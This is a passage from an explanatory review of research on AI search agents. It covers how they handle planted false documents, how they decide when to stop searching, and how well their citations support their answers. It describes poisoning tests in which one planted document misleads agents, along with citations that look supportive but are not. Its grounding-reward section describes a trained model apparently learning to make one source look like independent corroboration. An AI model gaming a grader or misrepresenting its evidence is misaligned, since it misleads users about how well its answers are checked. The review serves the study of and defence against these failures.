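| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat any choice as correct, because the evidence doesn't resolve the conflict. But if the records are a fair guide and nothing else separates the sources, the source with the better record is right with probability 7/8. A model that has to choose should always side with that source, so swapping the records should change how often it picks a given source by 100 percentage points. GPT-6 Sol does this. Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identifies the better record but doesn't use it to choose.

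GPT-6 Sol scored low for separate roots, but it did respond to independence in a more direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues had two people report the same thing, either from one shared record or from two separate ones, which changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points and GPT-5.4's by 75. The weight a model gives to independence therefore depends on what other cues are present, so one test can't show how it will treat independence in general.

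Instructions also helped the two larger models respond to the records. Restating the relevant facts next to the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Organising the facts in a table and adding a rule for weighing them raised it to about 65 points in both. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B didn't respond to the records under any of these conditions, although the rule did make its answers depend more on whether reports had separate roots.

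Zhang and colleagues told the models each source's record, so the models could use it without any calculation. Neither they nor Song and colleagues tested impossible statistics. Their results show that some newer models give full weight to a reliability cue that others ignore, but they don't show whether those models would check an analyst's numbers before trusting them.

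## When search agents stop looking

In most of the tests of conflicting sources, the models were given all the evidence and only had to weigh it. A search agent also has to decide when it has seen enough. It may miss a record that would have corrected its answer if it stops too early, but searching for too long spends time and money on results that don't change the answer.

### A false summary among true records

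*DRNoise* (2026) tests what agents do when a search turns up an easy wrong answer. It has 100 research tasks, each with two chains of records that lead to the right answer, although no single record states it. Agents attempt every task in two conditions by searching a fixed collection of documents. In the clean condition, the collection contains the records and many background documents. The noisy condition adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer.

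One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. An agent that combines the records in either of two chains will find that the answer is Brindle Components. The first chain includes a directory that identifies vendor V-73 as Brindle and V-18 as Orison Fabrication, along with records of certificate expiry dates and of scheduled and actual shipment arrival times. The second uses accounts-payable codes and records of punctuality at the gate. The planted document, a short review in a trade publication, names Orison instead.

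Refuting the review takes less work than finding the right answer. One late shipment or an expired certificate would rule out Orison, but an agent must also rule out every other supplier before it can name Brindle.

The main measure, conditional deference, is how often an agent gives the planted answer in the noisy condition on tasks it solved in the clean condition. In one run, GPT-5.4 solved 81 tasks in the clean condition and gave the planted answer to 68 of them in the noisy condition, so its conditional deference was 68/81, or 84%. The table gives averages over three runs.

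| Model | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

A model's accuracy on the clean tasks doesn't predict how well it resists the planted document. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same clean accuracy, but MiMo gave the planted answer far more often. Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it had solved so few of the clean tasks.

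### What the agents had already found

The agents usually found some true evidence even when they failed. In the GPT-5.4 run, every attempt in the noisy condition retrieved both the false document and at least one true record. But the average number of searches fell from 7.1 in the clean condition to 4.5 in the noisy one, and the share of attempts that retrieved a complete chain fell from 45% to 16%.

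Even in the clean condition, GPT-5.4 gave 81 right answers but retrieved only 45 complete chains, so it reached at least 36 of its right answers without a complete chain. Sometimes pieces of the two chains may together have been enough to establish the answer. In other cases, the agent may have guessed correctly from partial evidence.

Most of the failures look like early stopping. GPT-5.4 switched to the planted answer on 68 tasks, and on 58 of them it finished without retrieving every record in a chain. On the other ten, it retrieved a complete chain but still gave the planted answer. It retrieved a complete chain in only 16 noisy attempts, so at least ten of those 16 ended with the planted answer.

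*DRNoise* also examines three failed attempts in detail. In one, the agent had to find a project's code name but stopped after two searches, before it had found any record linking the experiment to a name. In the clean condition, it had searched four times and answered correctly. In another, the agent had to choose a branch office whose battery was online, but it chose one whose battery was listed as under maintenance in a record it had already retrieved.

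In the third, the agent had to find a supplier whose April shipments had all arrived on time. The search results showed that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06, and they contained enough to identify the right supplier, Palisade Coatings. The record of the late shipment came up again in the ninth and last search, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. It had needed only five searches to get the right answer in the clean condition, so searching longer didn't help in this case. The agent failed much like the models that could spot impossible statistics but still relied on them.

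### Prompts and easier evidence

A general instruction to verify the answer raised GPT-5.4's noisy accuracy from 12% to 28%. It told the agent to check that the retrieved documents supported its answer, and to keep searching "rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". An agent could follow the first half by rereading the planted document, which fully supports the wrong answer.

Two more specific instructions worked much better. One warned the agent that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told it to check them against the underlying records. The other required at least two records supporting the answer. These instructions raised accuracy to 67% and 64%, and lowered conditional deference from 84% to about 20%. But like the checklist for statistical flaws, they told the agent what kind of trick to expect.

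Better access to the evidence also helped. When the researchers replaced one of the two chains with a report that stated the right answer, noisy accuracy rose to 63%. When they gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, it solved every task without the false document and 91% of them with it. So the model can nearly always reconcile the evidence when it has all of it.

Conditional deference was 83% when the false document was presented as an audit report and 84% when it was presented as a trade review, so the document didn't need to look official. The rate fell to 54% when the same claim appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post.

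The effect was somewhat weaker in MiroFlow, another agent framework running GPT-5.4. Its accuracy fell 48 points, from 70% to 22%, compared with 66 points in the main framework. MiroFlow's accuracy started lower and so had less room to fall, but it also kept a larger share of its clean accuracy (31%, compared with 19%). MiroFlow ran only once, with different search limits, so the framework's design may not explain the difference.

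### A model of stopping

*DRNoise* includes a mathematical model that separates finding a refutation from using it. Let *r* be the chance that the agent finds evidence against the false answer before it stops. Let δ₀ be the chance that it gives the false answer if it hasn't found such evidence, and δ₁ the chance if it has. The overall chance of the false answer is then

*d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁*

Suppose an agent finds a refutation half the time. It gives the false answer 90% of the time without a refutation and 10% of the time with one. Its overall rate of false answers is then *d* = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. If it searched more and found a refutation 80% of the time, *d* would fall to 26%. But more searching could not bring *d* below 10%, because the agent sometimes ignores the refutation it finds.

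The GPT-5.4 run gives a rough idea of how large δ₁ can be. The model gave the planted answer on only 8% of tasks when it had all the records from the start, but on at least ten of the 16 tasks where its own searches turned up a complete chain. The sample is small, and those 16 tasks may have been unusually hard. Still, the gap suggests that agents use evidence less well when it arrives piece by piece, after they have seen an answer.

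The researchers also construct a case to show that a perfect score in the clean condition guarantees very little. An agent must pass through *m* stages of evidence to refute a false claim, and each search completes one stage. Without the false claim, it always continues to the end and gets the answer right. Once it has seen the claim, it has a chance *s* of stopping at each stage and repeating it. The chance that it gives the false answer is

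*1 − (1 − s)^m*

With a 20% chance of stopping at each of three stages, the agent gets through all three with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2%, so it gives the false answer 48.8% of the time. A larger search budget makes no difference, because an agent that has already answered doesn't use the rest. Lowering the chance of stopping to 5% would cut the rate of false answers to 14.3%.

The agent is more likely to give the false answer when some searches find nothing new. If only half of its searches complete a stage, the agent has a 20% chance of stopping at each step, a 40% chance of advancing and a 40% chance of having to try again. Its probability of completing a stage before stopping is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds, and its probability of completing all three is 8/27. Even with an unlimited budget, it would give the false answer about 70% of the time. These are constructed cases,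 not estimates for real agents, whose chance of stopping probably changes with what they find.

### How far a built corpus represents the web

The noisy scores don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the document that states the answer directly is always false in the noisy condition. An agent that ignored every such document would do as well as in the clean condition. On the web, a page that answers the question directly is often right. GPT-5.4 got about 18% of the tasks wrong when it had to work from records alone. If it could use only one method, it would do better accepting direct answers than reconstructing them from records, as long as fewer than about 18% of the direct answers were wrong. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the threshold would be about 4%.

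The collection also made the truth unusually hard to find, because no true document stated the answer and the agents saw only short extracts. The organisations were fictional, so the agents couldn't use a publisher's reputation or anything they already knew.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source programs that write long research reports in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* They ran each program with three models, including DeepSeek-V4 Pro, on open-ended research questions from an existing benchmark. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion the researchers had chosen when there were no planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Planting more documents made little difference.

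Timing mattered much more. The agent adopted the false conclusion in about 40% of reports when it saw the misleading documents before starting its research, 44% when it saw them during the research, and 86% when it saw them just before writing. Further searching may displace a false claim, though a model may also give more weight to whatever it read most recently.

Zhu and colleagues then gave Google's Gemini Deep Research the documents as local files while it searched the live web. The tool adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three, so access to the real web was not enough to correct the error. However, an assistant has some reason to trust a file its user supplied, so the same text might be less persuasive on an unknown website.

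In one of the open-source programs, an instruction to verify evidence lowered adoption from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. With one model, using both defences worked less well than either alone, perhaps because the second agent searched the same collection and found the misleading documents again.

An accurate page can still mislead an agent. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) describes agents that found accurate evidence about a slightly different question and used it to answer the question they had been asked. Telling the agents to check that the evidence met the question's exact conditions helped but didn't solve the problem. The tests added pages to the search results artificially, so they don't show whether a real search engine would have ranked those pages highly.

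### Results on newer models

More searching can't correct an error that appears in every result. Yang, Song and colleagues (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, 2026) let agents search the live web but rewrote the results to contain a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the wrong answer about half the time. Even on questions they had answered correctly without searching, they adopted it 33–40% of the time.

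In the main experiment, with 14 mostly smaller models, agents tended to search more when the results were wrong, whereas GPT-5.4 searched less in *DRNoise*. The difference makes sense if the agents had noticed that the results conflicted with what they already knew, which isn't possible with fictional suppliers. But the extra searches returned the same wrong answer. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results reduced how often they adopted the wrong answer only from 75% to 70%.

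Shopping is a clearer test of early stopping because better options are available to find. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built online shops in which exactly one product best meets the user's request. Agents shopped with and without common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and rankings that favour certain products. The shops favoured randomly chosen products, but never the best one.

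In the hardest version, the shop had 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at high reasoning effort, bought the best product 90% of the time without the sales techniques, but failed in all 50 attempts when the shop used them. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements. Li and colleagues call this "premature search closure". They accept that stopping after a few good options is reasonable when the first results are a fair sample, but in this test the shop chose which products appeared first.

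Newer models do better in smaller shops. With about 70 products and low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52% of the time. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. In the large shop, high effort alone had failed, but the model's score rose from zero to 80% when a program made it set out the user's goal before browsing and verify its choice before buying. The model could therefore search properly but didn't do so by default. None of these studies tested the GPT-6 models that OpenAI has since released.

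### Where search agents go wrong

Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared early stopping with other mistakes in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*. They examined complete records of agents' work on 403 questions from four benchmarks. The agents ran in the MiroFlow framework on two models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and the open-weight MiroThinker-30B, and GPT-5 classified their errors. The table adds up the results from the four benchmarks.

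| Classification | GPT-5-mini | MiroThinker-30B |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 113 | 198 |
| Stopped too early | 174 | 18 |
| Poor search queries | 67 | 79 |
| Relied on search extracts without opening pages | 38 | 34 |
| Overlooked evidence it had found | 6 | 50 |
| Followed irrelevant leads | 5 | 26 |

GPT-5-mini's main fault was stopping too early, which it did on 43% of the questions. MiroThinker rarely did this, but it more often missed evidence in its results or searched off topic. Rewards that make a model check for longer would probably help GPT-5-mini more than MiroThinker, which already searches at length.

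The classifications depend partly on whether the final answer was right. When classifying, GPT-5 could see the correct answer, and its instructions defined success as retrieving everything needed to support that answer. On every benchmark, the share of MiroThinker's attempts classified as error-free was within three percentage points of its accuracy. Yu and colleagues take this match as confirmation that their categories are valid, but a classifier that relied mostly on whether the answer was right would produce the same match.

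GPT-5-mini's results are more informative because the two measures sometimes differ. On one Chinese benchmark, it answered 41% of questions correctly but completed only 19% without an error. At least 22 of its right answers there came from searches that GPT-5 judged faulty, mostly because the agent had stopped too early. A score based only on final answers would give it full credit for these.

Two other results suggest that smaller agents and those trained by reinforcement learning often stop searching too early. *DoGBench* (2026) cites SeekBench, a study in which search agents trained this way answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of attempts. *HALT* (2026) tested a signal that shows when the retrieved evidence covers every part of a question. A 7-billion-parameter agent stopped before that point on 51–79% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

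### Searching too much

Agents also keep searching when they could stop. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examined 523 searches by Search-R1, an open search agent trained by reinforcement learning, on 200 questions. The agent could already have given the right answer before 27% of these searches. On 60 questions, the extra searches used more computation without improving the answer. On ten others, the agent had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. Stopping at the best moment every time would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%.

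These figures rely on hindsight, because an agent doesn't know during the search whether its current answer is right. The measure counts a search as unnecessary even when it confirms the answer in an independent source, so some of the 27% may have been worthwhile checks.

The case for stopping is stronger when a question has no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave older models, including GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. When the researchers let o4-mini search more times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, while the computation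 it used kept rising.

Agents can keep searching even after judging their searches useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always judged such results useless, but after five in a row, it stopped and answered on only one of 284 questions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it answered 114 of them correctly.

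Telling smaller models how many steps they had left made them answer, but usually only at the last step. Doubling the limit from eight steps to sixteen led the models to make about twice as many searches on a failing source, with no better results. A stopping rule in the prompt had only a partial effect. The rule worked reliably only when the program running the agent enforced it by blocking further searches after five useless results in a row.

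The enforced rule raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success from 50% to 60% across a range of conditions, including some in which the tool worked or recovered. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes stopped on its own. When the tool never worked, the rule raised Sonnet 5's success from 40% to 51%, but across all conditions the gain was only two percentage points and not statistically significant.

This test rewarded guessing, because it counted unanswered questions as wrong. Because the search tool had failed completely, the right answers had to come from the model's memory, so they were correct but ungrounded. An agent that reported the failure would better serve a user who wanted a checked answer.

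A good stopping rule must depend on what the agent has found, not on how many searches it has made. The coverage signal in *HALT* does this, both ending needless searches and showing when an agent should continue. In *VeriTrace*, Zhao, Long and colleagues (2026) built a research agent that keeps a list of what it still needs to know. The agent stopped when its notes looked full if it lacked the step that compared new findings with this list. Without a separate step that compared each result with what it had expected to find, it searched more but its reports improved little.

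## Whether citations show real and independent support

Once a search agent has written its answer, five questions help a reader judge what the citations are worth:

- Does the cited page exist?
- Does it support the claim attached to it?
- Is it a credible source for that kind of claim?
- Do the citations lead back to more than one evidence root?
- If the sources disagreed, does the answer report it?

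A simple program can usually answer the first question. The next two require a person or a language model to look at the page and its publisher, and the last two require comparing several pages.

### Splitting an answer into claims

A paragraph may contain ten facts and two links, with some of the facts on the linked pages and others nowhere. Researchers therefore split an answer into single claims and compare each one with the evidence. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, did so in four steps:

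1. A language model divides the answer into short statements and keeps only those that assert something.
2. It rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone. "It opened on 11 May 1986" becomes "The Bob Marley Museum opened on 11 May 1986".
3. A search program cuts the cited pages into passages of 500 characters and picks the five closest in meaning to the statement.
4. The language model reads these passages and labels the statement supported, contradicted or unverifiable.

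The first step also removes statements that only report what other people claim. Otherwise, an assistant that wrote "posts online say the vaccine contains microchips" would lose marks because the evidence contradicts the posts.

The score depends on the rules for splitting the text and matching it to citations. Some checkers apply a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Models often cite this way, but under this rule a sentence that the model added from memory counts as a bad citation. A page may also support only half of a sentence. The checker instructions in *CompareDR* (2026) class that as partial support and tell the checker not to fill in missing steps.

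Language models do most of this grading, and they make mistakes. *AtomCite* (2026) had two people audit automatic labels and found enough errors to reverse the ranking of systems that check citations. Small differences between models in such studies are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

### Whether the page exists

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links from ten models and research tools made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all now several generations old. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and if there was no copy, they counted the address as invented.

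Depending on the model, 5–18% of links failed, and 3–13% of all links looked invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates of both. For OpenAI's research tool, 10.1% of links failed but only 3.5% looked invented, which suggests that most of its failed links were to real pages from an out-of-date index. The archive is incomplete, so some links that looked invented may have pointed to real pages that it never saved.

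Rao and colleagues then let three models run the same test on their own links before answering. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, also ran the test but kept proposing links that had already failed.

This is an easy test to pass without improving the evidence, because a model could replace an invented address with any page that loads.

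### Whether the page supports the claim

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4, gave when answering biomedical research questions. All of the citations were to real papers or clinical trials. The cited work supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%. In the other 15.9%, the model had cited the wrong work. When a different language model did the grading, the share of wrong citations was 10.6%.

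In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports and tested each citation in three ways. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
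| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens one of these links and glances at the page will nearly always find the right topic, so a quick check is falsely reassuring. The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call "factual accuracy", measures whether the cited page supports each claim, not whether the claim is true, because their grader only compared the claim with the page.

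When the limit on agents' tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims dropped from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think that models with more pages to read lose track of which fact came from which page. Another possibility is that longer research produces sentences that combine several pages. The grader tested one page at a time, so it could fail every citation in a sentence that the pages support together. In either case, a longer search may find better evidence but make the citations harder for the reader to check.

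### Whether the source suits the question

A page can support a claim and still be a poor source for it, as when a marketing blog is cited for medical advice. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured both unsupported claims and poor sources. They asked ten models with web search, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity, the same 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from medicine and law to programming. They then compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages.

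GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, did the classifying. Each citation got three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

- Fidelity measured how accurately the sentence reflected the page. 30.6% of citations failed.
- Suitability measured whether that type of source was credible for the subject. 27.1% failed.
- Alignment measured whether the page's purpose fitted the question, which an advertisement cited for a factual question would not. 5.1% failed.

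The overlaps between these failures imply that just over half of all citations failed at least one test. Because answers usually contain several citations, 71–96% of answers, depending on the model, had at least one that failed. An answer with a failed citation may still be correct and well supported overall.

No model did well on both fidelity and suitability. GPT-5 failed on fidelity 42.3% of the time and on suitability 8.0% of the time, while Claude Haiku failed on fidelity 12.3% of the time and on suitability 30.1% of the time. Seo and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but the results are weak evidence that improving one score makes the other worse. Models from the same company had very similar results, so the comparison has little more than five independent data points, one for each company.

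The answers often didn't show how good their citations were. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while those from Google and Perplexity cited marketing blogs that mostly didn't support what the models wrote.

Suitability depended on the type of publisher, so a specialist's careful blog could fail on a medical question. Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58% of the cited addresses. Forums often blocked access, so they argue that the true failure rates are higher. That is plausible for suitability but less clear for fidelity, since a model can quote a forum accurately.

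### Fact-checkers and believers

Vykopal and colleagues judged credibility by a publisher's record. They chose 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local issues. In the second half of 2025, they asked ChatGPT (with GPT-4o and GPT-5), Perplexity and Qwen Chat about each claim in six ways, three as a fact-checker who wanted to test it and three as a believer who wanted it confirmed. That made 600 conversations for each assistant.

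Most of the credibility ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. The analysis left out sources without a rating.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations citing a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
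| Claims supported by any cited source | 82.8% | 84.5% | 86.0% | 74.1% |
| Claims supported by a credible source | 77.3% | 75.5% | 81.1% | 71.6% |

Posing as a believer made little difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources rose from 1.8% to 2.7%, but the margins of error overlap, and Perplexity's share of credible sources was 86.3% for both kinds of user. The number of sources cited mattered more. Only 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited so many that 15% of its conversations included a disinformation site. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, about 60% of the facts in that answer relied on such sources.

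An answer may link to a propaganda site to show where a false claim began, so such a link isn't always a mistake. The credibility rates count that link the same as one offered as proof. They also don't show whether the assistant told a user who believed the claim that it was false.

GPT-5 looks much better here than in *Verified Misguidance*, partly because the two studies measured different things. Vykopal and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any source cited in the answer supported it, whereas Seo and colleagues checked each citation against its own page. In an answer with 20 sources, the link beside a claim may lead to the wrong page while another source contains the evidence, so a reader who opened only that link would not find it.

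### An audit by journalists

Journalists graded the assistants' answers in an audit by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. According to EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers date from late May and early June 2025, so they come from products that are now a year and a half old.

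The broadcasters asked 3,113 questions, and the main results cover 2,709 answers to a shared set of 30. Of these, 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each. Without Gemini, the overall sourcing figure would have been about 18%.

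Gemini's result may partly reflect the wording of the questions. Each began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", and Gemini often credited the broadcaster while linking to another site or to nothing. Few ordinary users ask for sources in this way. The broadcasters also had an interest in the results, since they were judging how assistants treated their own journalism. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in a similar earlier BBC test to 37% in this one.

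The Finnish broadcaster Yle described many of the links as "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but don't support the claims. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT links but used only three. One of the unused links was about a mumps outbreak in 2012.

Some accurate citations did not show where the information originally came from. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes an answer about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake that Perplexity credited to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, although the articles came almost entirely from news agencies such as AFP. A reader who checked the figure on another broadcaster's site could be reading the same AFP report again rather than finding independent support.

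### Four answers of "1945"

Checking citations one at a time can't expose this kind of false corroboration. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, propose a method that considers an answer's sources together. They illustrate the need for it with four agents that all correctly answer "1945":

- Agent A cites two sources with separate evidence roots.
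- Agent B cites three sources that share one root.
- Agent C finds conflicting evidence but ignores it.
- Agent D cites conflicting evidence as if it supported the answer.

An outcome reward gives all four full marks. Counting citations would be worse, because it would put B ahead of A.

The method, called Cross-Source Evidence Grounding, grades an answer using up to six questions about the answer and everything the agent retrieved. Grading stops at the first question the answer fails, and that question's number becomes the score. An answer that fails none of them scores 7.

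| Layer | What the answer must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cite an existing, relevant document for its main claim |
| 2 | Cite at least two sources that support the claim |
| 3 | Have support from at least two evidence roots |
| 4 | Acknowledge any real conflict among the retrieved sources |
| 5 | If the sources agree, claim no more or less than they do; if they conflict, state which source holds which position |
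| 6 | If the sources conflict, weigh them by authority, date and consistency |

B therefore scores 3. C scores 4 if its supporting sources are independent. A scores 7 if it doesn't overstate its sources and there was no conflict to report. At layer 6, an answer can also pass by stating that the evidence can't settle the conflict and explaining what is missing.

At layer 3, two sites that reprint the same press release share an original source, while two reporters who interviewed different witnesses to the same event don't. Identical quotations or unusually specific matching figures suggest copying.

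Zhao and colleagues applied this method to 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own test of correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the assistant cited several web addresses that led back to a single evidence root. Another 85 passed every layer. Roughly 54 answers reached layer 4 with conflicting sources. In 32 of these, the assistant ignored the conflict, and only five passed the remaining layers. The answers were mainly in Chinese and came from one service, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

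A single original source is sometimes enough. For example, a company's own announcement may be all anyone needs to confirm when it released a product. But listing three copies of that announcement still misleads readers about how much checking the agent did.

### Training a small model to grade evidence

Zhao and colleagues wanted a grader efficient enough to use in training. Real answers rarely reached the later layers, so the researchers built examples that did. They kept real questions and the retrieved pages, added documents where a scenario needed them, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen layer or pass them all.

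At first, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and short length found 90.5% of the added documents with no false positives. A grader could have learned that rule instead of reading the evidence, so the team matched the documents' formatting to that of the surrounding pages. Frontier models then regraded the examples, and human experts chose 1,160 of them as a benchmark.

The grader was Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. It was trained first to imitate correct judgements by the larger Qwen3-32B, then by reinforcement learning with a reward for each correct verdict. The share of benchmark examples it scored exactly right rose from 38.3% to 83.9%. Always guessing 5, the most common score, would have been right 22% of the time. GLM-5.3-Flash, a model 80 times larger, reached 86.6% without special training, but wrote 6.4 times as much text for each judgement. The extra text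 adds up, because the training experiment needed about 300,000 calls to the grader.

In the experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the grader as a reward model to train Qwen3-8B. They kept the question, the search and the retrieved documents fixed, so the model learned only to write a better-grounded answer from those documents. A score of *y* earned a reward of (*y* − 1)/6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the training, then graded the model's answers to 512 questions from before and after training.

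| Score | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |
| **Mean** | **2.83** | **4.19** |

Much of the gain came from answers that had failed layer 1, which usually means that their citations were missing or irrelevant. If training had only given 166 of those answers a usable citation, and they had then scored as the other answers did before training, the mean would have risen to about 3.77. That would account for roughly two thirds of the improvement. The rest suggests that the model also got better at using its sources. The number of answers that passed every layer doubled, but only to 50 out of 512.

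### How the score could be inflated

A model trained on a grader's scores may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes, for example by presenting copies of one report as independent sources. Zhao and colleagues devised a test for this. If every retrieved page that supports a claim repeats the same press release, no truthful answer can score above 3, a limit they call the "honest ceiling". A score of 5 on such a question would mean either that the grader had misjudged the sources or that the model had learned to disguise copies as independent sources.

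The paper describes dividing the evaluation questions by this ceiling but doesn't report how many answers exceeded it. The main safeguard is therefore that a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did the final grading. This protects against quirks of the small reward model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the same six-layer rules, so it would also have rewarded any behaviour those rules encourage.

One such behaviour is adding a redundant citation. An answer with one good source scores 2, and the same answer with a second link to a copy of that source scores 3, so the model was rewarded for making one source look like independent corroboration. After training, the number of answers scoring 2 fell from 42 to 4 and the number scoring 3 rose from 123 to 172, though these totals don't show how the scores of individual answers changed.

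### Grounding is not truth

An answer could deserve a score of 7 and still be false, because the grader compares it only with the documents the agent retrieved. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using their grader alongside a test of correctness. They trained the model without reference answers and don't claim that the training made it more accurate.

The checker in *CompareDR* gives two verdicts on each claim, one on whether the original citation supports it and one on whether all the available evidence does. Suppose an answer correctly says the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1986 but cites only the Facebook post that gives no opening date. If the checker also had the Daily Gleaner's report, it should find that the evidence as a whole supports the date but the original citation doesn't.

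## Training rewards for answers and for evidence

Most developers reward agents for correct final answers or for answers that people prefer. These signals are easy to collect, but they can train an agent to skip checking its sources. Few developers reward agents for how well an agent's sources support its answer, as the cross-source reward model does.

Many search agents learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts the same question several times, and each attempt gets a reward. The training program calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training encourages attempts with a positive advantage and discourages those with a negative one. Under an outcome reward, a lucky guess and a checked answer in the same group both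 earn 1, so training encourages them equally.

### What an outcome reward teaches

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) measured how rewarding only the answer affects the evidence an agent presents. Their agent, built on the small and now old model Qwen2.5-7B, searches medical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, then writes a summary of the evidence, with citations, and an answer. It first learned by imitating good examples. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward then raised its average accuracy on four medical benchmarks from 69.6% to 74.6%.

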